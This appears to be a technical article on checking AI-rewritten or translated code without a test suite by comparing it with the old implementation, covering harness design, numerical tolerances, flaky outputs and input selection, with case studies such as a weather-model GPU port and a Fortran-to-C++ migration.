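# Checking AI-written code without a test suite by comparing it with a reference implementation

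## What characterisation and differential tests are, and what a match shows

Testers can check a program that has no tests by comparing it with a reference implementation. They run the new program (the *candidate*) and an older program that does the same work (the *reference*) on the same inputs and look for differences. An input on which the two behave differently is a *mismatch*. Compiler developers used this method in the 1990s. It has a new use now that AI systems rewrite existing code, because much of that code came without tests, and the old version may be the only record of what the new one has to do.

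### The oracle problem

A test needs an input and a way to judge the output. A computer can easily generate millions of inputs, but judging the outputs is hard. McKeeman (1998) called it "the ugliest problem in testing" in *Differential Testing for Software*.

*The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, by Barr, Harman and colleagues, defines a *test oracle* as a procedure that distinguishes a system's correct behaviour from its incorrect behaviour. It also describes an ideal "ground truth" oracle, which always gives the right answer but is available only in trivial cases. A formal specification is a good substitute where one exists. Most testers in industry have neither, so a person reads the outputs and decides whether they are correct.

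Take a payment system that charges a fee of 2.5%, in whole cents, on amounts of zero or more. For an amount of x cents the old code computes

`(25*x + 500)//1000`

where `//` divides and throws away the remainder. Since 25x/1000 is x/40, and the extra 500 adds one half before the division cuts off the fraction, the formula rounds x/40 to the nearest whole cent and sends exact halves up. On an amount of 100 cents it gives 3. The exact fee is 2.5 cents, so is 3 right? Nothing in the code can settle that. The company may have a contract under which halves go up, or a programmer may have used the first rounding that came to mind. A test suite would at least hold somebody's earlier answer. Without one, all anybody has is the fact that the system charges 3.

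### Storing the old answers

Michael Feathers, a consultant who writes about old code, proposed to put the question of correctness off. Feathers (2002), in *Working Effectively With Legacy Code*, a paper that preceded a book of the same name, treats the lack of tests as the mark of legacy code, whatever its age. For such code, correct behaviour is "defined by what the set of classes did yesterday". The book supplies the term *characterisation test*, for a test that "characterizes the actual behavior of a piece of code", in the passage that the blog alvarogarcia7 copies from page 186. Feathers's recipe has five steps, which a November 2025 post on the ploeh blog, a site about software design, also reproduces:

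1. Get the piece of code running in a test harness, which is code that can call it and inspect the result.
2. Write an assertion that is certain to fail.
3. Read the actual behaviour off the failure message.
4. Change the assertion so that it expects that behaviour.
5. Repeat.

For the fee, a tester might assert that 100 cents gives −1, run the test, see it fail because the result was 3, and change the assertion to 3. Feathers, in *Characterization Testing*, does the same with a function that seems to strip HTML-like tags from text. The test is first named "x" and has an expected value of null, because the tester doesn't yet know what the function does. Feathers concedes that writing a test this way feels like cheating.

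Step 2 calls for a failing assertion because programmers quite often write assertions that pass whatever the code does, and watching one fail rules that out. The ploeh blog warns that editing the assertion in step 4 could bring the same mistake back. Its author sometimes writes the assertion that should pass first, then breaks the code on purpose, watches the test fail, and restores the code.

The expected values in these tests have to come from running the code, but an AI writing the tests may fill in values that seem sensible instead. A tutorial from the programming site freeCodeCamp gives the example of a discount that applies when a customer's age is greater than 65. A model may assume the usual business rule and write a test that expects the discount at exactly 65, where the code gives none.

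Sometimes the value the code returns looks wrong. Feathers's tag-stripper turns "<>" into an empty string, and whether that is a bug depends on who relies on it. Feathers once fixed a bug and then heard from users who had depended on it. Feathers therefore argues that a system in production "becomes its own specification", and advises keeping the test, marking it as suspicious and finding out what a fix would affect.

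### Running both programs side by side

McKeeman worked on the problem while testing C compilers at the computer maker Digital. In *differential testing*, the tester generates inputs mechanically and runs each one through two or more comparable programs. If the results differ, or if one program crashes or never stops, the tester has, in McKeeman's words, "a candidate for a bug-exposing test". This saves labour because a machine can run millions of inputs and, for usable software, very few produce a difference that a person has to examine.

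A difference is only a "candidate" bug, because the program under test may not be at fault. The C standard leaves some choices to the compiler, so two compilers can disagree and both be right. The fault may also be in the program used for comparison, as it was for most of the bugs that Digital's testers found. McKeeman foresaw the use that matters for AI rewrites when he considered a company replacing an old compiler. The new compiler needs to duplicate the old one's behaviour so as not to upset existing customers, and differential testing will flag every new result, "correct or not", that disagrees with the old one.

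A characterisation test stores the reference's output in advance, so the tester later runs only the candidate and compares its output with the stored one. This works even after the reference is gone, but only for inputs that somebody ran while it was still available. A differential test runs both programs each time and compares their outputs. It needs a working copy of the reference, but it can take any new input without anyone having to supply an expected value.

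McKeeman gives conflicting advice on stored outputs. He writes that a check for unchanged results "serves no purpose unless the result is known to be correct", but later recommends adding generated tests to a suite with the compiler's current output as the expected value. If the output then changes, the developers will at least know that one of the two versions was wrong. The later advice is more useful for a program without tests, and it is close to Feathers's position.

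Now suppose an AI rewrites the fee code in Python as

`round(x/40)`

This is shorter and looks equivalent, but Python 3 rounds exact halves to the nearest even number. Dickinson (2010), in *r82051*, a change to Python's own documentation, records the switch from the earlier rule, which rounded halves away from zero, and uses `round(2.5)` as its example. This rule surprises people. Bronson, in *Change in Python 3's "round" behavior*, a 2018 mailing-list thread, rounded 2.5 in JavaScript, Ruby, Perl, C++, Java, Go and Rust and got 3 every time, while Python gives 2. A programmer or a model could easily make this mistake by carrying over a habit from any of those languages.

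The two formulas can disagree only where x/40 falls exactly halfway between two whole numbers, which means x = 40k + 20 for some whole number k. The exact fee is then k + ½. The old code returns k + 1. The rewrite returns whichever of k and k + 1 is even, so it agrees when k is odd and returns k when k is even. Putting k = 2m gives x = 80m + 20. The programs therefore differ exactly when x leaves remainder 20 on division by 80, and then by one cent. (Python's division yields a floating-point number, but its error is far too small to matter here for amounts up to at least 10^15 cents.)

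| Amount x (cents) | Exact fee | Old code | Rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| 60 | 1.5 | 2 | 2 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 3 | 2 |
| 140 | 3.5 | 4 | 4 |
| 180 | 4.5 | 5 | 4 |
| 1,000 | 25 | 25 | 25 |

The two implementations agree on every multiple of 1,000 cents, because 1,000 is 25 × 40 and there is nothing to round. A tester who tries $10, $20, $50 and $100 therefore gets four matches.

### Refactoring, translation and rewriting from behaviour

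How much of the old program the AI can see depends on the job. In a *refactoring*, it has the source code, stays in the same language and changes only the structure. *Detecting Behavioral Changes in Python Refactoring Implementations with Foundation Models* (2026) lists what a refactoring must preserve: outputs, exceptions, externally visible state, timing and synchronisation, and any other externally observable effect. *Foundation Models as Oracles for Refactoring Correctness Detection* (2026) takes the standpoint of client code, which is other code that calls the program, so it counts a result that no longer compiles as a change in behaviour. In one of its Java examples, the original program prints "ok", but the refactored version throws an out-of-bounds exception because some code has moved into a new method and the program now reads the array element `x[0]` before entering it.

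A match does not show whether the refactoring achieved anything. The survey *Test-Driven Approaches to Software Engineering with Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a program the AI left unchanged may preserve its behaviour perfectly without meeting the request.

*Translation* moves the program to another language, so the reference and candidate no longer share a compiler or libraries. *SEDCoT* (2026), which covers translating COBOL with language models, compiles the original programs with GnuCOBOL and uses their behaviour as the ground truth. It tested each program on 500 generated inputs, and no translation matched its original on all of them. The reference here is the COBOL source as GnuCOBOL runs it, and a bank's own compiler may handle some cases differently. *Re-Testing LLM-Based C-to-Rust Translations Against Their Original C* (2026) applies the same idea to eleven systems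 that translate C into Rust.

The third job is *rewriting from observed behaviour*, where the AI has no source code. *ProgramBench* (2026), a benchmark of this task, supplies an executable and its documentation. The AI may not look for the source or submit the original executable in a thin wrapper. *SpecFirst* (2026) states the problem more formally. The target is a deterministic command-line program, and the AI may run it and read its documentation. The AI must then write code that builds into a new executable, which is scored by hidden tests. The AI uses the reference to learn what to build. If its trial runs never reach some branch of the old program and the documentation does not mention that branch, the candidate will lack it unless the AI guesses it. In a refactoring, the AI could have found the branch by reading the source.

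### What agreement establishes

Write T for the finite set of inputs that a tester ran, R(x) and C(x) for the observed behaviour of the reference and the candidate on input x, and ≈ for the comparison between them. A run without mismatches establishes this much:

R(x) ≈ C(x) for every x in T.

The statement is true of the fee programs when T = {1000, 2000, 5000, 10000}, even though they disagree on one amount in eighty. The survey *Test-Driven Approaches to Software Engineering with Large Language Models* notes that a discrepancy refutes equivalence, but a finite run without one does not prove it, and that a reviewer should report such a run as evidence about the behaviour tested. It is also easy to define T too narrowly. Under the heading "Forgotten Inputs", McKeeman warns that command-line flags, configuration files and environment variables are inputs too. Digital's first test with generated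 flags exposed a compiler that could not compile its own header files.

The tolerance in ≈ can hide as many faults as the choice of T. If the tester allows a difference of one cent, no input will reveal the fee fault. Some tolerances are justified. *Kaizen* (2026) tests translations of scientific programs from CUDA, Nvidia's system for programming graphics chips, to OpenMP, another standard for parallel code, and allows small numerical differences because floating-point precision varies between the two versions. But "the outputs matched" means little unless the reader knows how large a difference would have counted as a mismatch.

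Whether two versions match also depends on what the tester observes. freeCodeCamp describes a function that cancels an order by changing its status, saving it, releasing the stock and writing an audit entry. A test that compares only the returned status would pass a rewrite that never releases the stock.

A comparison can also report a difference where there is none. Miceli Barone, Belle and Payani (2025), in *Program Semantic Inequivalence Game with Large Language Models*, trained models to find inputs on which two programs differ. An early version of their harness checked whether two outputs were the same object in memory rather than whether they had the same value, so it counted some pairs of programs as different even though their outputs matched. A model trained on those pairs seemed to improve from 2.8% to 7.4% on one benchmark. With the harness fixed, the figure was 2.5%.

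No tool can do away with T by deciding, for every pair of programs, whether they agree on every input. Miceli Barone and colleagues call two programs equivalent if, on every input, they either both halt with the same output or both run forever. For any program A and input n, let P be a program that ignores its own input, runs A on n and then returns 1, and let Q be a program that returns 1 straight away. P and Q are equivalent exactly if A halts on n. A tool that could decide equivalence for every pair of programs could therefore also decide, for every program, whether it halts, and Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no algorithm can do that. Miceli Barone and colleagues prove the stronger result that no algorithm can always find an input that separates two programs, even when they are guaranteed to differ. The hard pairs are those where, on each input that separates them, one program halts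 and the other never does. If both halt with different outputs on some input, a search that runs all inputs in interleaved steps will eventually find such an input, but nobody can say in advance how long it will take. *Towards Differential Program Analysis* (2003) therefore uses heuristics to guide the search. A proof may still be possible for a particular pair, as with the fee formulas, where a few lines of arithmetic settled the question for every amount in the stated range.

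Even if the new program matched the old one on every input, both could be wrong. Barr and colleagues call an oracle sound if everything it accepts is right. If the old program is the oracle and the comparison is exact, the oracle is sound only on inputs where the old program is right. Barr and colleagues also describe the *pseudo-oracle*, a second version of a program that a different team produces independently. Agreement between independent versions is some evidence of correctness, since both teams would have had to make the same mistake to agree on a wrong output. An AI that worked from the old source is not independent in that sense, because it may have copied a fault that makes both programs produce the same wrong output.

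Either fee could be correct. On Bronson's thread, some contributors defended rounding to even because rounding every half up adds a small upward bias over many transactions, and others answered that users expect halves to round up. If the company's contract specifies rounding to even, the old system has been overcharging by a cent on some payments and the AI's rewrite corrects it, quite possibly by accident. The comparison would flag that correction as a mismatch, 3 against 2, just as it would a new fault.

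## Building the harness: recording the old program and comparing outputs

The fee formula is easy to compare because it takes one number and returns another. In a working payment system, the formula would probably be part of a function that also reads the clock, writes a row to a ledger and sends a bank a request to move the money. A harness for that function has to supply the time and capture the ledger row, the bank request and the returned value.

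### Where to drive the old code

The harness needs a boundary, a point where it can pass inputs to the old code and collect the results. The easiest boundary is around the whole program, where the harness runs it from the command line with files and flags and records the output. The two programs can then have entirely different internals, but a mismatch in their output could originate anywhere in the code.

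Hoshino, Kato and colleagues (2026), in *Validation-Centric AI-Assisted GPU Porting*, drew much smaller boundaries for this reason. They used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to move the Japanese weather model CReSS onto graphics processors (GPUs). CReSS has 387 regions of Fortran code that run in parallel. A test run covering 30 minutes of a real typhoon used 162 of them, and each of those got its own harness. Small boundaries also catch errors that would shrink before reaching the final output, because later components can partly reduce the error from a faulty earlier one, as *MKEvolve* (2026), a paper on AI-written GPU code, notes.

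Testing a small region of code on its own requires recreating the program state it depends on. A cloud calculation deep in a weather model, for example, works on data produced by hours of simulated weather, which random numbers would not resemble. The CReSS team therefore had the agent add code to the old program that wrote the relevant variables to disk, which is called dumping. The agent then built a small standalone program for each region that loaded the dumped inputs, ran the region and compared its results with the dumped outputs.

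This took more than 2,000 dump instructions, so an agent that got 99% of them right would still leave about 20 wrong. To find the variables, the team turned on a compiler option that rejects any variable not explicitly declared as shared or private, then took the list from the error messages. The compiler could not show which variables were valid under which settings. With some physics options off, CReSS passes a tiny dummy in place of a full array, and trying to dump the full array causes a crash. In one run, the agent attributed such a crash to the dump routine and kept rewriting the routine until a person stopped the run.

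### What to record

At the chosen boundary, the tester lists everything the old code does that something outside it could notice.

| What the old code does | What the harness keeps |
|---|---|
| Returns a value or prints text | The value, or the normal and error output separately |
| Fails | The exit code or the kind of error |
| Writes files | The name and contents of every file that changed |
| Writes to a database | The rows that differ before and after |
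| Calls another system | Each request, with its contents and order |
| Changes memory that outlasts the call | Global variables, and any memory the caller passed in |

Error names rarely carry over when a program is translated into a new language, so the tester also has to decide which failures count as the same.

The last row is easy to forget. The C function `decode6`, from a benchmark collection, returns nothing and writes its two results into memory that the caller supplies. A harness that compared only return values would therefore pass any rewrite that didn't crash. *When LLM Decompilers Recompile More and Preserve Less* (Liu, Raff and Micinski, September 2026) tested several rewrites of `decode6` in a study of decompilers, which turn machine code back into source code. The original C function is the reference, and the decompiler's recompiled output is the candidate.

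For each function, the tool writes a small driver program and runs a *fuzzer*, which generates inputs automatically, on the original. It then replays those inputs on two builds of each version. One build includes AddressSanitizer, a memory-error detector, and the tool uses it to find crashes and hangs. The tool uses the other, plain build to compare the return value, the bytes the function wrote and the program's global variables, which it matches by name. It ignores the stack, the heap and the processor's registers because their layout can change with each rebuild.

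Two of the AI decompilers produced versions of `decode6` that passed all ten tests supplied with the benchmark. On the input (100, 16, 8), one wrote 8 and −2 where the original writes 12 and 6. Across the three benchmarks that came with tests, 4.9% of the 12,133 candidates that passed every supplied test behaved differently from the original on the fuzzer's inputs, and 77% of those produced a different output without crashing.

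The study also used 291 functions from GitHub libraries, which came without tests. LLM4Decompile, a model that tidies up the output of the conventional decompiler Ghidra, raised the share that compiled from 75% to 90%, but the share that matched the original fell from 74% to 62%. Its code diverged from the original for 28% of the functions. Results or stored state changed in 23% of the functions and 5% crashed, so a harness that checked only for crashes would have missed most of the faults. These divergence rates are lower bounds, since testing more inputs or comparing more of memory could only reveal more differences.

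### Stand-ins, clocks and seeds

A harness can't let both versions charge a real customer. It needs a *stand-in* for the bank, a piece of code that accepts the same calls, gives a prepared reply and records what it received. Testers use the same device to run COBOL programs away from their mainframes, and a stand-in for a language model can replay a stored response. A sketch for the payment function looks like this:

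```
def observe(charge, amount):
    clock = FixedClock("2026-01-15 09:00")
    db    = copy_of(starting_database)
    bank  = RecordingBank(reply="accepted")
    try:
        outcome = ("returned", charge(amount, clock, db, bank))
    except Exception as error:
        outcome = ("failed", kind_of(error))
    return outcome, db.rows("ledger"), bank.requests
```

The tester calls `observe` once with the old function and once with the new one, and compares the two results. Each call gets a fresh copy of the database, because otherwise the second version would start with the first one's ledger row already in place. The stand-in bank accepts every request, so without the list of requests, a rewrite that asked it to move ten times the right amount would still match the old code. The tester also needs a second prepared reply, one that refuses the payment, to find out what the old code does when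 a real bank refuses.

Old code rarely takes its clock as a parameter like this. If it gets the time from the operating system, the tester can intercept the call from outside the program or make a small edit to the old source. Intercepting the call is safer, because any edit to the reference could change the behaviour the tester wants to record.

Language models can write much of this set-up, though in one large trial they managed it only about half the time. *Synthesizing Executable Specifications to Improve AI Programming Agents* (Jain, 2026) describes R2E, a system that builds harnesses for single functions inside Python projects from GitHub. R2E used GPT-4-Turbo, a model from 2023, to write the set-up and the inputs, and got the expected outputs by running the original function. For one function that reads folders of signal recordings, the harness creates a temporary directory, fills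 it with suitable files, calls both versions of the function and compares the number of entries and the size and position of each.

R2E gave the model each function along with all its direct and indirect dependencies. Half of the harnesses worked when the dependencies were all in one file, and 46.3% worked when they were not. The working harnesses covered about 95% of the branches in the code. Among the failures, 40% came from values or types the function could not accept, 15% from badly formatted data and 21% from the environment, such as the file system. In another 25%, the equality check failed even though R2E was comparing each function with an identical copy. Complex objects often have to be compared by particular attributes, because a plain equality test can fail even when they match.

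Today's models would probably do better, but set-up still fails often enough that newer tools are built to handle it. *Prefactory* (2026), a system that rewrites code to use existing libraries, has a model write a comparison script with more than ten inputs. If the script fails because of its set-up or stand-ins, the model gets up to three more attempts to fix the script, without changing the rewritten code. This keeps faults in the harness from being counted as faults in the rewritten code.

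Some programs give different outputs for the same input. *On the Flakiness of LLM-Generated Tests* (2026) lists the usual causes, including system time, random numbers without a fixed seed, collections with no defined order, threads, uninitialised variables and state left over from an earlier run. In *FlakyGuard* (2025), a study of unstable tests in industry, thread scheduling was the most common cause, and random iteration order accounted for 33%. Most of the remedies are simple. The harness can fix the clock and the random seed, start every run fresh, and use one thread where the program allows it. It can also sort a collection before comparing it, if nobody who uses the output relies on the order.

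If the two programs draw different random numbers, their outputs can differ even when the new code is correct. *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?* (Agarwal, Garg and Singhal, 2026) compared AI-written *kernels* (functions that run on a GPU) with the standard versions in PyTorch, a machine-learning library. The harness at first did not reset the random seed before setting up the AI-written version, so the two versions received different random weights, and three correct kernels appeared to be off by 140%. When the new program is in a different language, the same seed may still produce different numbers, because the two languages' random number generators can differ. The tester can then record the numbers the old program drew and feed them to the new one.

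### Storing outputs or running both programs

Stored outputs suit a reference that is slow, expensive or soon to be unavailable. One dump run of CReSS took about an hour, and the team could then check revised kernels against the files repeatedly. But a dump of the 162 regions at a single time step came to more than 400 gigabytes, so the team kept only the data from each region's last call. One region had a branch that did not execute in that call. The agent left the branch out of its standalone version, the comparison passed, and the fault appeared only when the whole simulation ran.

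Running the old and new programs together lets a tester compare them on inputs from everyday use. *Ladybird adopts Rust, with help from AI* (Kling, 2026) describes a port of part of the Ladybird browser's JavaScript engine from C++ to Rust. Kling, the project's founder, directed two coding agents through hundreds of small prompts and had about 25,000 lines of Rust after two weeks. This project had more than 65,000 tests, and all gave the same results as before. Kling also browsed the web with both versions running in lockstep, comparing them on the script of every page he visited. Ladybird (2026) keeps a setting that lets any developer do the same.

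Live comparison doubles the computing work, and the old program may need different hardware from the new one. *Kaizen*, the July 2026 study of scientific programs translated from CUDA to OpenMP, had to run the originals on Nvidia GPUs and the translations on ordinary processors. Its harness links the translation in as a library and starts the original as a separate program. Where both methods are possible, it makes sense to store a base set of outputs early and to run live comparisons for as long as the old machine is available.

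### Mistral's Fortran migration

Mistral's *Modernizing complex legacy code with AI agents* (September 2026) describes how the French AI company helped a European energy operator move 40,000 lines of a reservoir simulator from Fortran 77 to C++. Almost everything in the project depended on the harness. The simulator had no test suite, and its documentation was scattered across old PDFs and code comments.

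Fortran 77 keeps shared data in COMMON blocks, areas of memory that the whole program can access. In Mistral's example, the old code loops over all the cells of the reservoir, calculates the gas density in each and stores the results in a shared array called RHOG. The C++ version is a function that takes the gas properties and one pressure and returns one density, and the caller runs the loop. The team couldn't check the two versions line by line, so it compared the values they produced.

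The project built its comparison tools before migrating any code. The agents added routines to the Fortran program that exported its state at chosen points, and a test framework loaded those snapshots into the C++ code. In one run the old program gave an RHOG value of 42.71834, which became the expected value for the new density function. Instruction files described how the agents should use these tools.

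The client's reservoir engineers chose which intermediate values to compare in addition to the final results. This seems better than dumping every variable, because engineers know which quantities have a physical meaning. A new program with a different structure still has to calculate those quantities, but it may have no counterpart to a scratch array in the old code.

Mistral also had a parser draw the tree of which routine calls which, and more than a hundred agents documented the routines from the bottom of the tree upwards. The translation itself took three attempts to organise:

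1. One agent per Fortran subroutine worked alone for a week. The result ran, but it was Fortran in C++ syntax. Each COMMON block had become a global structure and the GOTO jumps were still there.
2. A planner, a coder, a tester and a quality reviewer, all of them agents, worked together on each module. The code was much better. But when the agents hit a difficult bug they tried a few fixes and stalled, and nobody was there to help.
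3. A person ran a workflow of coder, tester and reviewer agents, one module at a time. This one worked.

In the third arrangement, a module was a self-contained branch of the tree, usually under 10,000 lines. The agents proposed a C++ design and a reservoir engineer reviewed it. After approval, the work was divided into a queue of tasks, which the agents planned, implemented and tested in turn. A person then reviewed the code and asked for changes until it was ready to merge.

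Mistral sells this kind of work, and its account doesn't state a tolerance, the number of test runs or the number of mismatches found. The 40,000 lines were the first part of a 300,000-line program. Mistral also says the conditions were favourable because the old code was self-contained and still ran. The case is good evidence that a team can build such a harness for a program with no tests, but weaker evidence about how many faults the harness caught.

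### Exact comparison and normalised text

The simplest rule is that the two programs' outputs must match byte for byte. Kling required this of the Ladybird port, for both the parser's syntax tree and the compiler's bytecode. The rule removes the need to define "close enough", and it suits monetary amounts, file formats and anything else with one correct representation. But it also forces the new program to reproduce some of the old one's implementation details. To produce identical bytecode, the Rust code had to assign registers the same way the C++ code does.

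Exact comparison works badly on floating-point numbers. In double precision, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A rewrite that adds these numbers in a different order is just as correct but fails a byte comparison.

Text outputs often contain parts that should differ, such as the time of the run or the name of a temporary directory. The harness can *normalise* both outputs by replacing those parts with a fixed marker before comparing them. Liu and colleagues do the equivalent for memory addresses. The replacement should be as narrow as possible. Suppose the old payment system logs "09:00:03 fee 3" and the new one logs "09:00:07 fee 2". A rule that replaces only the time leaves "TIME fee 3" and "TIME fee 2", so the harness still detects the different fees. A broader rule that removes every digit would make the two lines identical and hide the mismatch.

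### Numerical tolerances

A tolerance of one cent per fee would hide the fault in the Python version of the fee code. A tolerance of one part in ten thousand on daily totals looks much stricter, but it can hide the fault too. Suppose 10,000 payments come in on one day, with amounts spread evenly and averaging $100. The rewrite charges a cent too little on one amount in eighty, so it gets 10,000/80 = 125 fees wrong. The fees are about 250 cents each on average, or 10,000 × 250 = 2,500,000 cents in total, so the two daily totals differ by 125/2,500,000, or 0.00005, which is within the tolerance. Comparing the fee for each payment exactly would show all 125 mismatches.

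For individual numbers, many harnesses use the rule

|c − r| ≤ a + b·|r|

where r is the reference's value, c is the candidate's, a is an absolute tolerance and b is a relative one. The absolute part causes trouble when the correct values are small. KernelBench, a benchmark for AI-written GPU kernels, sets both a and b to 0.01 for low-precision numbers. One of its tasks is softmax, which turns each row of numbers into positive fractions that add up to 1. The rows have 393,216 entries, so a typical correct value is 1/393,216, or about 0.0000025. A kernel that returns nothing but zeros is off by 0.0000025 and passes.

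Agarwal and colleagues found that a wrong kernel had passed their tolerance check, and for two days they had taken it for their best result. The kernel applied softmax to blocks of 1,024 entries instead of whole rows of 393,216. Each block added up to 1, so each row added up to 384, and the values were typically 384 times too large. The kernel passed because these values were still only about 0.001, well inside the tolerance. The team's new check divides the size of the whole error by the size of the whole reference output, and the result must be within 0.02. An array of zeros fails because its error is exactly 1. The team also checks that softmax rows add up to 1, which needs no reference.

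A purely relative tolerance fails in the opposite way. The CReSS harness calculated

e = |c − r| / max(|r|, 10⁻²⁰)

for every element and accepted values up to 10⁻⁵. In one kernel the reference value was exactly zero and the GPU gave a value 1.9 × 10⁻⁸ away, which comes to a relative "error" of 1.9 × 10¹². In another, the old program calculated a temperature of 233.16002 kelvin and the new one 233.16000, the smallest difference that single precision allows at that size. The code compares this temperature with a threshold of 233.16, so only the new version applied a correction for latent heat, and the outputs moved apart. Five of the 162 kernels produced a single-element mismatch of this sort, and the model's developers judged all five harmless.

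A tester who has an array of results also needs a way to turn many differences into one number. *Kaizen* offers three *error norms*. L1 adds up the absolute differences, L2 takes the square root of the sum of their squares, and the max norm takes the largest. The choice can decide the verdict. Compare a million results that are each off by a harmless 10⁻⁸ with a million that are all exact except for one, which is off by 0.001:

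| Differences | L1 | L2 | Max |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁸ in each of a million values | 0.01 | 0.00001 | 0.00000001 |
| 0.001 in one value | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 |

The L1 norm is ten times larger for the harmless run than for the faulty one, while the max norm separates them clearly. However, the max norm can miss a small error in the same direction everywhere. If each of a million values is 0.0009 too high, they all pass a limit of 0.001 on the largest difference, even though the L1 norm is 900.

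*Kaizen* uses the check that a program's own developers wrote, and uses the norms only where there is none. Every program in its evaluation had such a check. It tested translations of 16 programs by three fairly small models that its authors had earlier tuned for this task, so the scores don't indicate what current models can do. They do show that successful compilation is weak evidence of correctness. One model's 61 translations of a three-dimensional vector product all compiled and matched the original, while its translations of a convolution routine compiled 94% of the time and none of the 252 matched.

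A translation error may change the output only slightly, as happened with a simulation of nerve cells. The translation had dropped the line that counts down the period in which a cell cannot fire again. Both versions agreed on three inputs supplied by the developers. *Kaizen* then generated a run of 1,280 cells for a single time step, and for the first cell the printed results were 0.000 and 0.001. The program's own tolerance was 0.001, and a tolerance of 0.002 would have let that value through. None of this model's 393 translations of the simulation passed, but that figure needs some care because *Kaizen* counts a translation as correct only if it matches the original on every input, and on some generated inputs the original failed its own check while a translation passed.

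Critics have called KernelBench's tolerance of 0.0001 for single-precision numbers both too strict and too loose. *KernelBench-Verified* (2026) calls it too strict, because a GPU adds numbers in a different order from PyTorch, and uses 0.001 instead. Agarwal and colleagues showed that even 0.0001 accepts a softmax that returns all zeros. Shi (2026), in *Beyond atol and rtol*, argues that no fixed tolerance is adequate. One correct kernel needed a tolerance of 0.00625 on ordinary inputs and 0.125 on inputs that magnify rounding. PyTorch's default settings rejected 24% of correct runs in Shi's study, often because the reference was less accurate than the new kernel. In one case the exact answer was about 0.0014649, the kernel was right to four significant figures, and the reference gave 0.0018158.

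Developers who keep seeing false alarms tend to loosen the tolerance. Shi searched the history of 11 GPU libraries and estimated that developers loosened tolerances about 2.5 times as often as they tightened them. One test allowed a difference of 0.5, checked only a single slice of the output, and missed a memory fault. Shi's alternative is a tool that calculates the allowed rounding error for each element from the reference calculation and the number formats it uses. On one GPU, it caught 116 of 124 planted faults, compared with 59 to 83 for four fixed rules, and raised no false alarms on 33,960 correct runs.

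That method is elaborate for an ordinary migration, but parts of it are still useful. A tester can calculate the reference in higher precision where possible, set a separate tolerance for each kind of output, and record the reason for its size. Some differences should count as failures whatever the tolerance. *A Contract-Grade Verifier for LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* (2026) counts a kernel as wrong if it crashes, or if it returns an ordinary number where the reference returns NaN, the code for "not a number". The harness should check for NaN separately, because the difference between NaN and any number is also NaN, and testing whether NaN is greater than something always gives false. A harness that reports a mismatch only when the difference is greater than the tolerance will therefore accept NaN in place of any value.

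### Running the old program against itself

Before testing a candidate, the tester should run the harness with the old program in the candidate's place. Both sides are then the same code, so any mismatch comes from noise or a fault in the harness. R2E did this with every harness and discarded those that failed. The CReSS team first ran each extracted region on the original type of processor and compared its outputs with the dumped ones at the same tolerance of 10⁻⁵. A failure at that stage meant that the extraction or the dump was wrong, because nothing had been translated yet.

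The tester should repeat the run on another day, in another directory and, if possible, on another machine, so that the repeat runs differ in the ways that real runs do. Two runs in the same second and the same directory will produce the same times and file paths, so comparing them won't reveal that these fields can vary. For each field that changes between runs, the tester can fix the cause, normalise the field or give it a tolerance based on the observed variation.

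Rare variation takes many runs to find. If thread timing changes the output in one run out of 20, the chance of seeing the change at least once in ten runs is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. For a 95% chance, the tester needs 59 runs. For their library functions and known-vulnerable functions, Liu and colleagues instead checked each difference after finding it, and counted it only if it appeared again in four re-runs of both versions.

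That filter removes false alarms, but it can also discard a real fault. An AI rewrite may introduce a race between threads or read uninitialised memory, and so give a wrong answer only occasionally. If the old program gave the same output in all 59 runs and the new one does not, the harness should report the instability as a change in behaviour.

### Speed, resources, security and readability

A candidate can match the reference on every output and still run much slower. Agarwal and colleagues cite a kernel that passed KernelBench's correctness check but ran 300 times slower than PyTorch. *Kaizen* stops a translation that takes far longer than the original, for example ten times as long, but leaves these timeouts out of its correctness analysis. The CReSS team measured all 162 kernels separately with a profiler, because needless copying between processor and GPU would not have changed the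 output. The finished port ran about five times faster than the original.

The harness also needs to measure memory use separately, because a rewrite that never releases memory can pass thousands of short test runs and then crash a server after a week.

Security is harder to measure, because two programs can return the same results on every test while one of them builds its database queries from unchecked text. Memory-error detectors help, but Liu and colleagues found AI-written code that read uninitialised arrays without setting off AddressSanitizer. They also tested 287 functions with known vulnerabilities, and in 25 of LLM4Decompile's versions, the input that crashed the original function no longer caused a crash. That is a serious loss for an analyst looking for the vulnerability. A company replacing the function could use the comparison to detect the change, but not to determine whether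 it is an improvement or the flaw has only moved.

No harness flagged the GOTOs and global structures in the C++ from Mistral's first attempt, so a person had to read the code and reject it. Kling, by contrast, accepted Rust that reads like C++, because a close copy was easier to compare with the original. Kling expects to simplify the Rust once the project is ready to retire the C++ version, and the awkward Rust version can then serve as the reference for a cleaner one.

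## Choosing the inputs on which to compare the two programs

A harness can reveal a fault only if it runs the programs on an input that triggers the fault. Such inputs are hard to find for the fee code. Its rewrite is wrong on one amount in eighty, and reading the code doesn't show which amounts, because each version is a single line that treats every payment the same way.

The tester can take inputs from records of real use, a list of likely trouble spots, a random generator or an analysis of the code. The tester can also ask an AI to look for inputs that make the two programs disagree. Each of these sources misses different faults. For all of them, somebody first has to decide which inputs are valid.

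### Deciding which inputs are valid

Binary search finds a value in a sorted list by repeatedly looking at the middle value and discarding half of the list. Suppose the old program uses binary search and the rewrite scans from the left. On the unsorted list [3, 1, 2], a binary search for 3 looks at the middle value, 1, moves right and never finds the 3, while the scan finds it immediately. The harness reports a mismatch, even though an unsorted list is not a valid input for binary search. The tester needs an *input constraint*, a rule that limits the comparison to sorted lists.

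A constraint can also be too tight. *DIFUZZI* (Dristi and Dwyer, 2026) describes a testing tool in which a language model writes the input generator. For a binary search, the generator produced sorted lists of distinct integers. That is fine if real callers never pass duplicates. If they do, the comparison will miss cases such as a search for 2 in [2, 2, 2], where the binary search returns position 1 and the scan returns position 0.

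*Re-Testing LLM-Based C-to-Rust Translations Against Their Original C* found both kinds of error in published checks of AI translations from C to Rust. One system's translation of the Zopfli compressor had passed a million random inputs of between 10 and 10 million characters. That range excludes the empty input, for which the original writes a closing block and the translation writes nothing. Another system accepted a program that crashes at n = 1, a value the system's fuzzer never tried. A third, FLOURINE, made the opposite mistake by counting differences on ranges whose minimum was larger than their maximum.

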